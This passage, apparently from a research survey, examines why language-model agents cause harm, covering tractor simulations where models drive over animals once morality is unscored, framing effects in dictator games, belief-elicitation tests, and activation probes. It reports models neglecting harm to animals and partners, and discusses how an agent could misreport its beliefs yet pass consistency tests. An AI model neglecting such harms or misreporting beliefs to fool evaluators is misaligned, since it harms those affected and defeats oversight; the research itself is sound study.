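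*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine language models in charge of tractors on a simulated farm. Each model ran a crew of two, which had to bring corn to a barn across a pasture containing animals, hay bales and rocks. An autopilot drove. When something blocked the way, it stopped and offered three options: drive over the obstacle, swerve around it, or leave the pasture. Swerving usually used 2 units of fuel, while driving over an animal used none. Animals did not count towards the score.

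The rocks and hay bales help to explain why a model runs over an animal. Hitting a rock uses 10 units of fuel and damages the tractor, so a model that understands the penalties and the controls should swerve. All nine models swerved around rocks at least 99% of the time. There is no penalty for hitting a hay bale or an animal, but a hay bale cannot suffer. A model that swerves around both hay bales and animals may be cautious or protecting the farmer's property.

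The table gives the share of encounters in which each of five of the models drove on. They were told that the crew would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and "your morality", a term the instructions did not define.

| Model | Animals | Hay bales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% |

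Terra and Sol look the same if we compare only how they treat animals. But Sol avoids almost everything, including bales, so its avoidance of animals is weak evidence of concern for them. Haiku flattens nearly every bale and spares nearly every animal, which is much clearer evidence that it treats animals and bales differently.

Brazilek and colleagues then removed morality from the list of scored items. All six reasoning models in this comparison went from sparing most animals to driving over at least 84% of them. Terra's rate rose from 0.4% to 100%. The prompt at each stop still named the animals, so these models neglected an immediate harm. When such a model neglects a later harm, impatience need not be the reason, because the model may not be counting the harm at all.

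The models' messages and reasoning help to distinguish the possible reasons why behavior stays the same when a probe changes a fact. The models had usually detected the animal, since most of their messages to the crew named it. Without the morality item, DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, found no penalty in its instructions and drove over a pig. It had recognized the harm but treated it as irrelevant to the task.

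Switching off reasoning while keeping the morality item raised Haiku's rate from 4.5% to 94.3%. Haiku probably needed to reason its way from "be moral" to "go around the pig", since switching off reasoning is unlikely to have removed a settled concern for animals. The models' treatment of a neighbour's corn supports this explanation. They took the corn under both sets of instructions, and were never prompted at the fence to consider whether they should.

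The models' response to the rocks proves that they acted on a stated cost to themselves, but not that they had predicted the animal's death, so it doesn't establish Brazilek and colleagues' claim that every killing was a choice rather than an accident. The prompt at each stop describes the option as driving over the animal at "no cost" and leaves out what happens to the animal. Terra killed three animals, all boars, and described one as "harmless" and another as safe to pass. Changing the option to "drive over it (this kills the boar)" would show whether failure to predict the death had played any part in the killings.

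Changing how much fuel a swerve uses gives a rough measure of how much the agent values the animal. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when a swerve used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8, so it was weighing animals against fuel. GPT-5 mini's rate did not change with the amount of fuel. Brazilek and colleagues stopped at 8 because driving over a rock uses 10 units, and beyond that point swerving around a rock would use more fuel than hitting it. This measure still depends on a forecast, since fuel matters only if it might run out. It never did, but the agents could not have known that.

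The size of the effect also depends on text that has nothing to do with animals. The instructions contained four leftover points about how the tractor works. When Brazilek and colleagues deleted them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 38.7% to about 4% and Sonnet 5's from 17.8% to about 3%. The rates stayed about as low when neutral text of the same length replaced the four points, so the shorter prompt did not cause the drop. Gemini's rate also varied from 38.7% to 45.1% over three runs at identical settings, so a probe has to produce a larger difference than that to be evidence of an effect.

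HarvestBench could test the effect of delay with one more change: the tractor will block a burrow, and the animals inside will die in three months, unless the driver swerves. If a model swerves for a pig in front of it but not for the burrow, it is responding to the delay or to the victims being out of sight. If it swerves for neither, the test doesn't show whether delay affects its choices.

### The same payoffs in other words

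An estimate of a model's concern for others may not carry over to a new setting if one line of the model's instructions can remove that concern. Cook and colleagues show this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another. In their version, the other player can refuse, but the divider then keeps everything, so a divider who wants only money should offer nothing.

Most of the models offered something near half. Cook and colleagues fitted a standard formula to the offers, in which the value of giving away a share p of the pot is

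v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is what the divider keeps. α measures how much the divider dislikes having more than the other player, and β how much it dislikes having less. Below an even split, each extra percentage point the divider gives away costs it one point of money and reduces its discomfort by 2α points. The divider therefore prefers an even split if α is above 0.5 and prefers to give nothing if α is below 0.5. Apart from Llama 4 Maverick, every model that could be fitted had an α between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with a cited estimate of about 0.42 for people.

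Cook and colleagues then described the same game as a currency trade, with the payoffs unchanged. A trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount of p, and receives the full market value if the buyer declines. Offers moved towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models fell to zero. Llama 4 Scout's α was about 2.6 in the plain game, but an agent that consistently offers nothing must have an α below 0.5.

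The disguise changes the recipient as well as the wording, replacing a fellow player with a financial institution. Someone might share money with a stranger but refuse to give a bank a discount, without any change in values. However, a smaller change in framing, which altered the model's role but not the recipient, had a similar effect. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the pot when it advised the divider, but gave about 44% when it played the divider in the same third-person story.

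The offers may not reflect concern for the other player. Phi 4's justification for offering 40% was that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted". But the divider loses nothing in this game if the other player refuses, so the divider has no reason to care about acceptance. Phi 4 seems to have applied reasoning from the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Under the formula, this mistake about the partner would count as generosity.

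Cook and colleagues chose the dictator game because beliefs about the partner should not affect choices in it, but these beliefs do affect choices if the model recalls the rules incorrectly.

### A partner with a record

An experimenter can test an agent's beliefs about a partner directly by changing the partner's past behavior and keeping everything else fixed, including the payoffs. The agent then has to form its own belief about the partner's next catch, which it would not need to do if it were told that catch. A fishing agent might read that its four partners each took 10 tons in every month of the previous year, or that they each took 20. Of the three fishers, only the distrustful one should catch less when the partners took 10.

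The partners' record has to come from another lake. If they had spent a year taking 20 tons each from this one, they would have emptied it, and the agent would then be responding to the depleted lake as well as to the partners.

A bad record may also change how much the agent cares about its partners. It might overfish to punish them, even if it expects them to behave well from now on. To test this, the experimenter can show the agent the record and then have it play a dictator game, in which it divides money with one of the partners and the partner cannot affect the split. If the agent shares less with partners who overfished, the record has changed how much it cares about them as well as how it expects them to behave. The experimenter would need to check that the agent understands the rules, given what happened with Phi 4.

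In the marshmallow test, which psychologists use to study self-control, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. A child who doesn't wait may be impatient, but may also doubt that the adult will come back with the second one. Telling these apart requires a factorial design, which varies both the delay and the adult's reliability and tests every combination.

An agent could be offered a choice between 10 tons of fish now and a larger amount that a partner has promised to deliver later. The experimenter varies the delay and whether the partner kept its last promise, and finds how large the promised amount must be before the agent waits. The table gives this amount for three hypothetical agents. The first has a monthly discount factor of 0.8 and trusts every partner. The other two do not discount delayed rewards, but they are wary of a partner that has broken a promise. The second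 agent thinks such a partner delivers half the time, however long the wait. The third thinks a deal with such a partner has a 20% chance of falling through each month.

| Agent | 1 month, promise kept | 1 month, promise broken | 6 months, promise kept | 6 months, promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 12.5 tons | 12.5 tons | 38.1 tons | 38.1 tons |
| Doubts the promise | 10 tons | 20 tons | 10 tons | 20 tons |
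| Doubts each month | 10 tons | 12.5 tons | 10 tons | 38.1 tons |

With an unreliable partner, the impatient agent and the agent whose distrust grows with each month of delay give identical answers, so an experimenter who varied only the delay would take both for impatient. Their answers differ when the partner is reliable. If a broken promise matters equally at both delays, the agent doubts the promise regardless of the delay, but if it matters more at six months, the agent thinks a longer delay gives the partner more chances to let it down. Only this second kind of distrust can be mistaken for a discount factor.

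### Money now, harm later

In one probe, a fisher is about to leave the lake for good, so it has no future catches of its own to protect. A trader offers to pay it for the lake's breeding fish. If it sells them, a village will lose 40 tons of fish. The experimenter raises the payment, measured in tons of fish, until the fisher accepts, and records that amount.

The payment arrives at once, so only the harm is discounted. The fisher should accept when the payment exceeds w · γᵗ · h, where h is the 40 tons, t is the delay in months and w is the weight the fisher gives the village. The table shows four versions for a fisher with w = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. This fisher foresees only half of the loss when it has to work the loss out for itself, and it thinks there is an even chance that other fishers will destroy the breeding stock anyway.

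| What the fisher reads | Payment at which it sells |
|---|---|
| The village will lose 40 tons today | 20 tons |
| The village will lose 40 tons in six months | 10.6 tons |
| How the fish breed, from which it could work out the loss in six months | 5.3 tons |
| The village will lose 40 tons in six months, and four other fishers have access to the breeding stock | 5.3 tons |

The immediate loss shows that the fisher gives the village a weight of 0.5, since 20 tons is half of 40. Dividing 10.6 by 20 gives 0.53, which is γ⁶, so γ is 0.9. The weight on the village cancels out of this division, so the experimenter can measure patience without knowing that weight. Dividing each of the last two amounts by 10.6 gives 0.5. In the version with the breeding rules, this is the share of the loss the fisher foresaw. In the version with other fishers, it is the fisher's estimate of the chance that the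 breeding stock would otherwise have survived.

The calculation works only if the fisher gives the village some weight. HarvestBench suggests that many models would give it almost none unless their instructions mentioned morality.

It also depends on the effect growing with the length of the delay. At one, three and twelve months, this fisher should sell for 18, 14.6 and 5.6 tons. A model that halves any harm described as "later" would sell for 10 tons each time. If tested only at six months, it would appear to have a monthly discount factor of 0.89.

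A version modelled on the hay bales would replace the village's loss with 40 tons of weed washing out of the lake. A fisher that still demands 20 tons is reacting to any mention of a side effect. A version modelled on the rocks would make the fisher itself lose 40 tons today. It should then refuse any payment below 40 tons. If it accepts less, it isn't acting on the stated amounts, and its answers to the other versions can't be trusted.

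If the fisher stays at the lake and loses the 40 tons itself in six months, it should sell for 21.3 tons, provided it discounts its own losses at the same rate as the village's. A higher figure would mean that it discounts its own losses less than the village's, a difference that a single discount factor would hide.

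## Belief elicitation: asking agents what they expect

The probes infer an agent's forecasts from the way its choices change. A researcher can also ask the agent to state them, usually as numbers or probabilities. For the lake, two questions matter most:

- If you take 20 tons this month and the other four take 10 each, how much fish will the lake hold next month?
- How much will each of the other four take this month?

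The question about the lake specifies what the partners do, so distrust of them cannot affect the answer, which should be 80 tons. The question about the partners leaves out the lake, and its correct answer is 10 tons.

The table shows what the three fishers would say, and adds the fisher that knows better but takes 20 tons anyway. In the last column, each fisher chooses between two guaranteed incomes, with no lake and no partners. One gives 20 tons now and 8 in each of the next eleven months, and the other gives 10 in each of the twelve months.

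| Agent | Lake next month | Each partner's catch | Income it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill fisher | 100 tons | 10 tons | 10 every month |
| Distrustful fisher | 80 tons | 20 tons | 10 every month |
| Impatient fisher | 80 tons | 10 tons | 20 now, then 8 |
| Fisher that knows better | 80 tons | 10 tons | 10 every month |

The refill fisher and the distrustful fisher each give one wrong answer, which identifies the fault. The other two fishers answer both questions correctly. If an agent answers both correctly but still makes a harmful choice, the remaining explanations are value weighting and belief-to-action failure. The choice of incomes distinguishes them because it states the consequences. The impatient fisher still chooses the 20 tons, while the fisher that knows better picks the steady income.

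The questions must cover everything the choice depends on. An agent may know that 40 tons will grow to 80 without realizing that its own share will stay at 8 for the rest of the year. It may also expect the fishing to end too soon for the loss to matter. A researcher should also ask what the agent expects in later months and how long it expects to fish.

A correct forecast shows that the agent foresaw the harm and ignored it only if the agent also had that forecast in mind when it chose. A model that works out the harm only when asked did not foresee it when choosing, but its answers look the same as those of a model that did.

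### Experiments with people

Economists used belief elicitation with people long before anyone used it with language models. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) measured preferences and beliefs separately in public goods games, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) studied play that did not fit the players' stated beliefs.

In the fishery, a researcher could measure preferences by asking each agent how much it would take if the others took 10 tons each, and how much if they took 20. The distrustful fisher would answer 10 and 20, and the impatient fisher would answer 20 both times. The researcher could then predict each agent's catch by combining its answers with its belief about how much its partners will take. If the actual catch differs, the agent is not acting on what it said.

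Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, checked people's choices in a similar way. Seventy-two students played several versions of a game in which everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to a set fraction (such as two-thirds) of the average wins a prize. Each student later predicted the choices of the 17 others in the session by spreading 17 tokens over 20 ranges of numbers. In a further task, the students saw their opponents' numbers before choosing, so they did not need to predict them.

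The researchers credited students with high strategic ability only if they found the best move in a two-player version, chose well against known numbers and acted consistently with their own predictions. Twelve of the 72 met all three criteria. The task with known numbers is worth copying for language models, because a bad choice there cannot result from a false belief about the opponents.

The students also played against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They chose lower numbers than they had against people, 23 on average instead of 29. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well or to cooperate. Both models chose 50. Any number below 50, including zero, wins against two opponents who choose 50, so these students' winnings would not have revealed that they had misjudged the models.

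### Two tests of a stated belief

A language model will give a probability when asked, but the number may be unrelated to its choices. Economists often check people's stated beliefs by assuming that people want more money. A language model's goals are harder to identify, so Yamin and colleagues designed two tests that don't require knowing them.

They applied the tests to medical diagnosis. The model reads a description of a patient and states the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and diagnoses the illness, rules it out or declines to decide. The researchers know whether the patient is ill but never tell the model.

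The independence test checks whether a model's decisions contain information about the outcome that its stated probabilities leave out. If the model acted only on its stated probabilities, then among patients given the same probability, those it diagnosed would be ill about as often as those it cleared. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 60% of those it diagnoses are ill, against 10% of those it clears. The model must have acted on something besides the stated 30%.

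The monotonicity test checks whether the model's choices follow its stated probability of illness. With two actions, the model should not diagnose the illness less often as that probability rises. With three, choosing one action more often can reduce how often the model chooses either of the others, so the researchers divide the stated probabilities into five groups and record how often the model takes each action in each group. They then look for values to assign to the actions, representing how much better each action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. The model fails if no set of values makes the average value of its choices rise from each group to the next.

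A cautious doctor might diagnose at 10% and a bold one at 60%, and both would pass the tests. The tests also allow some randomness in the choices, as long as it does not depend on further information about the patient. Yamin and colleagues prove that a researcher who assumes nothing about the model's preferences can test only these two conditions from outside the model in this setting.

The researchers gave four models 200 patients in each of four tasks, with five repetitions. The tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of independence. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the illness from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the prediction error, and in how many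 tasks the reduction was clearly above zero.

| Model | Average reduction in error | Tasks with a clear reduction | Tasks with clearly rising choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Every combination failed, but adding the decision clearly improved the predictions in only half of them. Yamin and colleagues describe the gaps as small for the strongest models. That description is fair on average, but less so for heart disease, where adding the decision reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

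The choices rose clearly with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six more, the data could not rule out a flat response. Only Llama-4 Scout on fever violated the condition. None of the four models showed a clear rise on diabetes.

### Why passing proves little

A model can pass the independence test because it has no information about the illness. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that states a random probability and then acts at random, so its action reveals nothing about the illness.

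Consistent behaviour has the same effect. A fisher that takes 20 tons whatever it reads will pass the independence test with any stated forecast, and its choices will be too uniform for the monotonicity test to be informative. Researchers most want to understand this kind of agent, but they would first have to vary the stock or the payoffs until it sometimes took less.

An agent can also pass both tests while misreporting every belief. Suppose it always reports half the risk it acts on. Its decisions carry no information that the report lacks, since anyone who knew the habit could double the reported figure. Its choices also still rise or fall with the report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deceive the tests. A pass shows only that a nearly rational agent with the stated belief could have made these choices, not that the model is such an agent.

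### The tests on a lake

For the fishery, the natural question is whether the lake will be depleted within a set period, such as six months. But a large catch helps deplete the lake, whereas a diagnosis does not make a patient ill. An honest agent could therefore fail the independence test simply because its own catch affected the outcome.

The researcher can avoid this by asking for two probabilities, one for depletion if the agent takes 10 tons and one if it takes 20. To get both outcomes, the researcher saves the state of the simulated lake just before the decision and runs it forward twice, once with each catch. For the independence test, the researcher checks whether the agent's actual catch helps to predict either outcome among decisions with the same pair of stated probabilities. For the monotonicity test, the researcher compares decisions with the same stated risk at 10 tons. If the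 agent wants the lake to last, then the higher the stated risk at 20 tons, the less likely it should be to take 20.

Depletion within six months must also be at least as likely as depletion within three, which gives a simple check on the answers. Yamin and colleagues used a stricter one, which would also tie the question about the lake to the question about the partners. If an agent sees a 40% chance that its partners will overfish, and puts the risk of depletion at 90% if they do and 20% if they don't, its overall figure should be

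0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

In the medical tasks, the models usually broke this rule by more than a simple statistical predictor did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this one. An agent's forecasts may therefore guide its choices even when the forecasts break the rule.

Payoffs raise another difficulty. In an ordinary fishery, the agent cares how many fish survive, so the chance of depletion does not cover everything relevant to its choice. The researcher can simplify matters by paying one point for each ton caught this month, plus a bonus of 40 points in six months if the lake still has fish. For an agent that cares only about its own points, the margin in favour of 20 tons is then

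10 − (p₂₀ − p₁₀) · W

where p₂₀ and p₁₀ are the two probabilities of depletion and W is what the bonus is worth to the agent today. An agent that does not discount at all has a W of 40, so it holds back once the extra risk exceeds 25 percentage points. If it keeps taking 20 tons until the extra risk reaches 50 points, W is only 20. The agent values a bonus six months away at half its size, which implies a monthly discount factor of about 0.89.

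Stated beliefs thus supply information that choices alone could not. But the calculation depends on the stated probabilities matching the ones the agent acts on. A perfectly patient agent that reports twice the extra risk it acts on would also appear to switch at 50 points, so the researcher would wrongly record a discount factor of 0.89 for it too.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether models act consistently when the same decision is described in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as the relative severity of two kinds of mistake, and as a bet with stated odds. An agent that understood the instructions would switch from not acting to acting at the same probability each time. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the description, and often needed a higher probability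 before they would place a bet. For these models, the switching point partly reflects the wording, and so would a discount factor calculated from it.

### Correct predictions, poor play

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found an unusually clear case of a model scoring lower than it could have by acting on its own predictions. GPT-4 played ten rounds of a game in which two players each pick one of two options. If they pick the same option, the player who favours it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If they pick different options, neither earns anything.

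The partner alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched the partner only half the time. It scored 50 points over ten rounds, but would have scored 85 by following the partner. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 could predict the other player's moves, and that it coordinated better when they asked it for a prediction before each choice.

Neither impatience nor selfishness can explain this, because in the rounds it missed, GPT-4 could have earned 7 points immediately instead of none, and its partner would have gained too. GPT-4 either did not make the prediction until asked or made it and failed to use it, and the improvement after the question fits both explanations.

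The same researchers also had GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 8 points each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 and leaves the other with nothing. One partner defected in the first round and then always cooperated, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 might have wrongly expected the partner to keep defecting, so the researchers told it exactly what the partner would do. GPT-4 then defected in every round, including the first.

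Here the correct belief was in the prompt, and the harmful choice was also the most profitable one, which suggests that GPT-4 gave its partner's points little weight. An agent that valued its partner's points at more than a quarter of its own would have cooperated with a partner it expected to cooperate. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the contrast between the two games is still useful. The evidence of accurate prediction is similar in both, but GPT-4 seems to have failed to use its forecast in the other game and to have been indifferent to its partner in this one.

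*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) reports a similar gap in rock-paper-scissors, where some models identified a repeating pattern in an opponent's moves but did not choose the winning moves in response.

### Bets against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models act on their stated beliefs outside games. They took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models how likely each event was. They then showed the models a market price for each event and told them to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market price is 45%.

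The models bet on the side their own forecasts favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. Poor arithmetic does not explain this, because GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly on a fair coin that the market had mispriced. The bets were not random either, since each model mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed the rule for how much to stake.

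The betting prompt may explain part of the result. It included an instruction to form a fresh estimate after seeing the market price, so the model may have acted on a different belief from the one it had stated earlier. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print for these questions also has only one worked example, a bet on "Yes", whereas the coin-toss prompt has one for each side. A model that tended to copy the example would consistently bet on "Yes" too often under both staking rules.

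Smolin and Wilder found much closer agreement between likelihood estimates and decisions in newer models. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. They then assumed that a single hidden number lay behind all 16 answers and used this to try to predict the decisions from the likelihood estimates, and vice versa.

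For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability was enough to recover over 90% of this predictive success. Weaker models did considerably worse on both counts. Researchers can therefore no longer safely assume that a model's stated forecast has little to do with its choices. However, these were all one-off decisions, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the result extends to other tasks. A fishing agent, by contrast, has to carry its forecast through a year of conversation and changing fish stocks.

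### Using a belief and forming one

In repeated play, forming the right belief may be the harder part. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studies hide-and-seek between a language model and one of several programs. Each player chooses one of two places at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse. Some of the programs form beliefs about the model's next move and update them after every round. Because the researchers wrote the update rules, they know what these programs believe and how likely they are to choose each place.

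They could therefore measure the model's forecasts separately from its play. Across 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best available move 66.7% of the time, and 96.3% of the time when they gave it the program's true beliefs. The model could evidently use a correct belief, but it was much less reliable at working one out from the record of past rounds. Asking it to spell out more of the opponent's thinking did not consistently help.

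Diagnosing a fishing agent that overfishes among cooperative partners therefore involves more than checking whether its forecast is accurate. If the agent fishes less once it learns what its partners expect of it, it had misread the record.

An agent can also play well without predicting well. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of the right moves. It won more points, but its forecasts of the opponent remained less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), which reads the model's view of its opponent from its activations, adds that a wrong view matters little when defecting is the best reply, because the model already prefers to defect when unsure. An agent that shows restraint in a fishery could likewise be taking modest amounts out of habit, without forecasting what will happen to the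 lake.

### When the question changes the choice

Asking an agent what it expects may make it consider something it would otherwise have ignored. An agent that has just written "80 tons" may notice that the lake is shrinking. It may also guess that the researcher wants it to protect the fish.

Yamin and colleagues cite experiments by Croson (2000) and by Blanco and colleagues (2010) as evidence that stating beliefs can change people's later choices. Akata and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-4, which coordinated better after stating its beliefs. In an experiment by Pal and colleagues, a user challenged the models' answers. When they had to state their confidence, most models became better at defending the answers they were sure of.

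Asking an agent what it expects can also hurt its play. Xie and colleagues compared matches in which the model only chose a place with matches in which it first described the opponent's strategy, predicted the next move and named the best reply. Against one of the belief-forming programs, the extra questions raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points over 50 rounds. As seeker, it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. With the extra questions, Qwen2.5-32B lost 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a simple program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Those older Qwen matches differed in other ways too, including an ambiguous instruction to the hider, so the questions may not account for the whole loss.

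Asking an agent for its forecast before it chooses may change the choice, either removing the neglect the researcher wants to diagnose or creating neglect that wasn't there. Asking afterwards can't affect that choice, but the agent can adjust its forecast to justify what it did. For example, a fisher that has taken 20 tons might report that it expected its partners to do the same.

The researcher can measure the effect of asking by running the same decision with no question, with the question about the lake, and with an irrelevant question of the same length, such as how many boats the village owns. If only the question about the lake reduces the catch, the agent probably did not use a forecast when it wasn't asked for one. The question could also reduce the catch by hinting at what the researcher wants, so it would help to add a condition with a question that mentions the lake's health but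 doesn't require a forecast.

### What separate conversations cost

Yamin and colleagues ask for the belief and the decision in separate conversations, so that asking about the belief cannot affect the decision. This works because a language model starts each conversation afresh. It is impossible with people, who remember the question.

The drawback is that the belief and the decision come from different runs of the model, and the reasoning in each run may lead to a different belief. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The answers generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning,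 sometimes by a large margin.

This can make an honest model fail the independence test. Suppose half of all lakes are thin and will collapse, and the rest are rich and will survive. When a model looks at a thin lake, it concludes in three out of four conversations that the risk of collapse is 80%, and in the remaining one that it is 20%. For a rich lake, the proportions are reversed. The model always fishes with restraint when it concludes that the risk is 80% and overfishes when it concludes that the risk is 20%.

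Among the lakes for which the model gives a probability of 80%, three-quarters are thin. A decision made in the same conversation adds no information about the lake, because the model always holds back after giving 80%. A decision from a separate conversation does add information, since 90% of the lakes where the model held back are thin, compared with 50% of those where it overfished. The model seems to have information that its stated probability left out, although it acted on its stated belief every time.

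Some of the 16 failures in the medical tasks may have this innocent cause. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. Averaging many answers for each case would reduce this noise. In the example, the average would be 65% for every thin lake and 35% for every rich one, and the decision would add no information beyond that average.

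Averaging doesn't help if the researcher wants to explain a particular catch. Five copies of a model at a full lake read nearly the same text, so any difference between their catches must come mostly from the reasoning in each run. A forecast from a fresh conversation can't explain why one copy took 20 tons and another took 10.

A compromise is to copy the conversation partway through, as Smolin and Wilder did. After the agent has read about the lake and begun to reason, the researcher asks one copy about next month's stock and lets the other choose its catch. Both copies share the reasoning so far, and the one that fishes never sees the question. A copy made too early misses the reasoning that settled the choice, and one made too late may already contain the decision. The method also requires the agent to reason in text. If it writes nothing before choosing, the two copies share only the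 prompt, and the agent may still have made the forecast only because it was asked.

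## Evidence from inside the model: reading and altering its representations

Researchers who have the model's weights can look for an agent's forecast in the computation that produced its choice, instead of asking the agent for it. They can also change the forecast partway through that computation and see whether the catch changes too.

### Reading a number and changing it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3-4B, a small model, has 36 layers, each producing 2,560 activations per token. A single activation rarely represents a concept a person could name, but a weighted sum of activations may.

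An internal probe is usually a weighted sum of this kind. Researchers run the model on many situations where they know the quantity of interest, such as next month's stock of fish, and record the activations. Without changing the model, they fit the probe's weights to best predict the quantity, then test the probe on situations they held back.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and 10·h₁ + 20·h₂ closely matches next month's stock in tons across many lakes. If h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 3, the probe's estimate is 80 tons.

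In activation steering, researchers change the model's activations instead of only reading them. While the model is running, they add a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the activations. If they add −1 and −2 in this example, the activations become 1 and 1, and the estimate drops to 30 tons, although the prompt still describes the same lake. If the agent then fishes less, its choice depends at least partly on something the researchers changed. If it fishes as before, the estimate was present, but the agent may not have used it to make its choice.

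### What models represent about their opponents

Sobotka and colleagues used three kinds of game to look for beliefs about opponents in the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the matrix games, the model reads a table of payoffs and a record of up to 30 earlier rounds, then chooses A or B. Its opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. In a variant of poker, three players bet on private cards numbered 1 to 20. In The Chameleon, a hidden-identity game, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, does not know.

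The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose. They trained probes to predict five things: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone), another player's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. They also asked the models to state the same five things in words.

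The probes were more accurate than the verbal answers on every target except the secret word. The researchers could not train an ordinary probe for that target, so they instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's representation of each candidate word.

An agent's stated forecast may therefore understate what it had worked out by the time it chose. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on hundreds or thousands of correct answers, while the models had no such training and had to answer without reasoning in writing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned first, gave much more accurate verbal answers in almost all the tests.

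A probe can also mislead by computing an estimate of the opponent's strategy that the model itself may never have computed. The activations contain a record of the opponent's past moves, and the share of rounds in which it played A is a good estimate of its strategy. A probe can calculate that share as a weighted sum of the activations.

To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw facts in the prompt (the past moves and payoffs, the payoff table and the round number) and compared it with the probes for Llama 3.1 70B. The raw-input predictor estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or at telling which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did well above chance on both. No weighted sum of the facts in the prompt gives either answer, so the model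 had probably done part of the calculation.

A fishery needs the same check. Unless the lake refills completely, next month's stock is exactly a weighted sum of the current stock and the five catches, so a probe that recovered it would not show that the model had forecast anything. The number of months until the lake collapses would be a better target, because computing it takes more than a weighted sum.

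The beliefs that the probes recovered were also fragile. With the two larger models, probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when each type had one strategy, but less than 65% of the time when each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds. The models' beliefs responded less to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the changes in belief and the ideal changes had fallen to less than half its starting value. A fishing agent with this weakness would be slow to notice partners who started overfishing late in the year.

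### Information that the choice leaves unused

For each matrix game, Sobotka and colleagues then calculated which action had the higher expected payoff if the model's belief about the opponent's strategy, as decoded by the probe, was right. Choosing that action would have raised the models' expected payoffs in about 95% of games.

This figure includes very small gains. The researchers scored each model on the probabilities it gave to A and B, so a model that put 99% on the better action still scored slightly below a rule that put 100% on it. They report that scoring only the model's most likely action leads to the same conclusion. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

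This is good evidence of belief-to-action failure, but the probe adds little to it. The payoff calculation uses the opponent's strategy, which the raw-input predictor estimated almost as well as the probe did. The model didn't need a belief about its opponent in about half of these games, because the researchers drew the payoffs at random and one action had the higher payoff whichever move the opponent made. A model that misses the better action in such a game has failed to use the payoff table in its prompt.

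The bias towards certain letters explains part of the failure. When A was the better action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was better. Llama still favoured the letter A when the researchers listed B first.

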